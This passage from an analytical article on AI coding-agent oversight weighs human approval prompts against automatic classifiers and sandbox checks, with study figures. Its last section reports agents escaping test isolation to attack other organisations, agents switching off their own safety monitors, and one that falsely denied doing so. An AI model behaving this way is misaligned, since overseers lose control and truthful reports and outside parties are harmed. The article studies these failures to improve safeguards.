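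The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of prompts in general, so testers late in a session may have been hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than users are to refuse an ordinary one. Part of the decline could be because the testers who had already answered 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random.

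Ordinary users might do better than the testers, who were working on someone else's project and had nothing to lose if it broke. A programmer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

The classifier's 89% is uncertain too. Anthropic, which sells the product, chose clearly dangerous commands and doesn't say how many different ones it used. If there were only a few dozen, repeated across 1,053 testers, three or four of them could account for all the classifier's misses, and a different selection might have given quite a different rate. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

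Still, these doubts would have to be very large to reverse the result. Even if real users were four times as attentive as the testers, they would stop 54% of dangerous commands, and the classifier would still stop a much larger share of commands like these.

### Fewer prompts or clearer ones

If people tire after dozens of approval prompts, they might be more useful as reviewers when asked less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) explores this with a model rather than real reviewers, and finds that sending more actions to a reviewer who tires can be less safe than sending fewer.

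The testers' figures can illustrate the idea. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session and one of them, at a random point, is dangerous. If the user has to approve all 200, and she catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, she has an 8% chance of stopping it. If a filter picks out 20 actions for her to judge, and the dangerous one is among them 89% of the time, her chance rises to 15%. If the filter blocked those 20 actions instead of asking her, it would stop the dangerous one 89% of the time.

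An independent experiment found no such improvement. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group answered a prompt for every action, and a second answered only when a language model referred an action to them. A third group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

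| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | User's own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The model referred ten actions to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. This meant 70% of prompts were about an action the user hadn't asked for, compared with 39% when people had to approve every action. Yet people refused slightly fewer of the unrequested actions when the model screened them first. Removing most of the false alarms didn't make people more suspicious, at least in a session of about 11 minutes. It might over a working week, since nobody had time to get tired in this study.

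Setting rules in advance did worst, mainly because people put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Perhaps they felt they had already been careful when they set the rules, but the study can't confirm this. Yan assigned the last recruits only to this group, so the comparison isn't fully random.

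Participants who were asked to approve every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones, over four times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. The two studies asked about very different things. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, and anyone can judge whether they want a lounge pass. Most coding agents show the raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies as the least informative type of prompt.

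Of the 290 reports of damaged files, 31 involved prompts that didn't tell the user enough. One prompt asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py". That command looks routine but could do anything, depending on what is in the file, so even an expert reading the prompt carefully would have to guess whether it was safe.

Even a clear description of each action may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a user needs may not be in the action itself. For example, an agent might ask to copy a customer list into a folder, and an hour later ask to share that folder with a contractor. Both requests seem reasonable, but together they give the contractor the customer list. A user who answers one prompt at a time has to remember the earlier request to understand what sharing the folder would do.

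### How often the classifier is wrong

A classifier that blocks too much will push users back towards bypassing it. In Anthropic's March 2026 tests on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the two stages together missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

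Even with a false positive rate of 0.4%, most of the classifier's blocks may be false alarms. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions the classifier would correctly block about 8 and wrongly block about 40, so only 17% of its blocks would be right. People tend to stop paying attention to warnings that are wrong this often. With an automatic check, the agent deals with the false alarm, usually by trying another approach, and the user may never know about it. Sparing users these false alarms is probably the biggest advantage of an automatic check over an approval prompt.

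Vorwerck reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block.

Anthropic found that in the cases the classifier missed, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) hasn't clearly approved overwriting the project's history. Anthropic warned in March that auto mode should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

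In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests they wrote, in which the goal was clear but the limits were not. They judged 253 actions that the agent took in response, and found that auto mode let through 81% of those that went too far. More than a third of the actions were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode's classifier never checks. When an expected command was unavailable, the agent often got the same result by editing a file.

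Of the 160 actions the classifier did check, it missed 70% of the harmful ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. It blocked harmful and harmless actions at about the same rate, so its decisions were nearly useless on these tasks. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% because they deliberately chose difficult requests. They also tested an early version of the classifier. Nobody has measured how well people would do on the same tasks.

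Other harmful commands look safe because the danger is in the files they use. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which normally deletes temporary files. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, and in one case that file makes it delete the source code. A classifier that reads only the command can't tell whether it will delete temporary files or source code.

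The researchers compared several safeguards on two sets of tasks. On 682 tasks with various traps, the agent caused harm 19.7% of the time with no approval and 14.8% with auto mode. On 102 tasks that hid the harm inside a tool, the figures were 71.6% and 62.7%. These reductions are only a rough guide to auto mode's value, because the researchers replaced the classifier's usual language model with another one and ran the agent without approval in different software.

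Their own system runs each command in a sandbox without network access and records what changes. A language model then compares the changes with the user's request, and the system undoes the command if the model rejects it. When they replaced Claude Code's classifier with this system and changed nothing else, harm on the hidden-danger tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. The system wrongly blocked only 2% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

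The comparison inside Claude Code is fair, and the improvement is far too large to be chance. But Wu and colleagues were testing their own invention, and they note that a malicious tool might detect the sandbox and delay its harmful actions. Showing people the same list of effects would be worthwhile, because a user who would approve "make clean" without thinking might well refuse "deletes all your source code".

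### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real work by having a language model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they can't show which mode causes less harm. Suppose there are 100,000 sessions of each kind. The safety system flags 1,000 manual sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm, and 3,000 auto mode sessions, 72 of which do. The percentages would match Anthropic's, but auto mode would have caused more harm.

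Users also choose their mode. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each command by hand on live systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm because the work is more dangerous. A fair test would assign the mode at random and count harm in every session.

Attackers can also target agents through prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or file in the hope that the agent will follow them. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 such attacks ten times each on several models. None succeeded against the three Claude models with auto mode. But without any permission checks, those models still resisted all but 0.09% of attempts on average (about 2 of 2,160), so auto mode had almost no attacks left to stop.

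The automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, a competing agent, had many more attacks to stop. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time without the reviewer and 5.8% with it, so it prevented about 95 out of 720. Auto mode had a lower final attack success rate but prevented far fewer attacks. Ranking the safeguards by that final rate would therefore mostly reflect differences between the underlying models.

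### When agents under test reached outside systems

In 2026, agents that companies were testing got into other organisations' computers. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five known cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in July and August. The main safeguard in such tests is isolation, such as a sandbox, which is supposed to keep the agents away from outside systems. Molige (2026), in *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, distinguishes incidents in which agents got around the isolation from those in which people had misconfigured it.

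The best-known case is of the first kind. In July a group of OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. So the isolation failed, and no other safeguard alerted OpenAI before Hugging Face went public.

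At Anthropic, the isolation was misconfigured during tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Claude models had breached three organisations in these tests, which dated back to April. A configuration mistake, like a disabled door interlock, doesn't necessarily disrupt normal work, so people may not notice it until something goes wrong.

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran tests with fewer barriers. Abdullahi (2026), in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, describes the tests as permissive and says they involved real external systems. Cross reports unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. This rate measures how often agents overstep when there are few barriers, not how often isolation fails.

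Agents have also disabled safeguards themselves. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases from October, both during ordinary coding jobs inside the company. One agent, instructed not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off the alerts meant for the security team. The other removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then denied it to the programmer. OpenAI also found several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

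OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring in particular. The first case resembles what a hurried employee might do, since the alerts conflicted with a literal reading of the instructions. The false denial is more worrying because it means that people can't rely on an agent to tell them whether its monitor is on. In that case, people had already noticed that the monitor was gone, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*.

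TechRadar reports that OpenAI also left a gap in this monitoring itself, by not requiring it for some of its weaker models. The company now plans to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring, and to automatically shut down any job that lacks a valid safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe to run. This would make the rule work more like an interlock, which should help with jobs that start unmonitored because somebody forgot. It will help less if reviewers start approving safety cases as routinely as programmers approve commands.
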